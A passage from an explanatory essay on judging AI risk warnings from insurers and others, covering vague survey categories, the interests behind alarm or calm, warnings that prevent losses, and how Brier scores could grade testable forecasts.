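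A vague category makes AI look like a larger single concern than it is. If 20 respondents fear faulty output, 20 fear new regulations, 20 fear AI-assisted hackers and 11 fear job losses, "AI" gets 71 votes, although a specific danger that worried 25 people would outrank each of the four. A vague category also makes the warning almost impossible to refute. A stolen password, a copyright lawsuit and mass layoffs could all count as confirmation, even though none of them is what a respondent worried about rogue AI agents had in mind.

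### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm?

Brokers and specialist AI insurers earn more when companies worry about AI. The article by Stanbrough and colleagues, for example, ends by offering the help of WTW's specialists. In *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, the insurer Chubb describes AI as leading to more severe and systemic losses. Insurers that want to raise prices or exclude AI from coverage can also use alarming predictions to justify this to clients.

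AI companies and their investors have the opposite interest. An AI company could lose customers and investors if people merely expected a disaster like the one AIUC describes. The company's lawyers may still want its prospectus to list the danger, so not everything it publishes will be reassuring.

Some companies have interests on both sides. Allianz sells insurance, invests hundreds of billions of euros, uses AI in its own business and announced a partnership with Anthropic in January 2026. So readers who know that a company has an interest can't always tell which way its estimate is biased, let alone by how much.

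Statements are more credible when they go against the speaker's interest. Allianz's statement that AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data is fairly credible because it gives clients a reason not to buy cover. Its description of confirmed losses as "the tip of the iceberg" helps sales, so it needs more evidence. Nobody knows the ratio of hidden to confirmed AI losses.

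### Warnings that prevent losses

Insurers can reply that they publish warnings to make people prepare. If a warning leads companies to prevent the loss, it will look wrong afterwards. Cyber insurance provides some evidence for this. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) reports that the severity of cyber claims was down by 50% in the first half of 2025 and the frequency of large claims by 30%, despite more attacks. Allianz credits better detection and response at large companies. A reader who saw only the claims might think the respondents who had just ranked cyber first were too worried.

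People could excuse any failed warning by saying that precautions prevented the loss, so that claim needs to be checked. One check is to compare companies that took precautions with companies that did not. If 1,000 prepared companies suffer ten serious losses and 1,000 unprepared ones suffer 50, the danger was real and the precautions probably helped. If both groups suffer ten, the warning was probably exaggerated or the precautions were useless. Careful companies may differ in other ways, such as having better staff, so the comparison works best between companies of similar size in the same industry.

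The reply also doesn't help with pandemics. The warnings were public for years, but governments did too little and the disaster happened. A warning that nobody acts on may be accurate, but it doesn't serve the purpose insurers say it has.

### What would a testable warning contain?

Anyone who wants to check a warning later needs to know what event it predicts, by what date, with what probability and with how large a loss. The best-known warnings all leave something out:

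| Warning | Event | Date | Probability | Loss size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz, 2018 | Strong AI on the market | Around 2040 | – | – |
| World Economic Forum, 2019 | Pandemics | – | – | 0.7% of world output on average |
| Allianz, July 2026 | Substantially more AI losses | – | – | – |
| AIUC, 2026 | A severe AI disaster | – | – | About $100 billion in direct damage |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% | – |

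A complete warning might read: "There is a 5% chance that a fault in one AI provider's models will cause at least $1 billion in insured losses during 2027." The insurer should also name who will decide whether the loss reached $1 billion. Because companies may act to prevent the loss, the insurer could give two probabilities, such as 5% if companies carry on as they are and 2% if most set up a backup model.

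A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better:

score = (probability − outcome)²

If three insurers forecast the same event every year for 20 years and it happens once, the insurer that always said 50% gets an average score of 0.25, where lower is better. The one that always said 5% gets 0.0475, and the one that always said the event was impossible gets 0.05. Scoring would therefore reveal within a few years that 50% was far too high, but even after two decades it would barely separate a good estimate of a rare disaster from a forecast that ruled it out. Insurers could learn faster by also forecasting common events, such as how many AI claims above $1 million they will receive next year.
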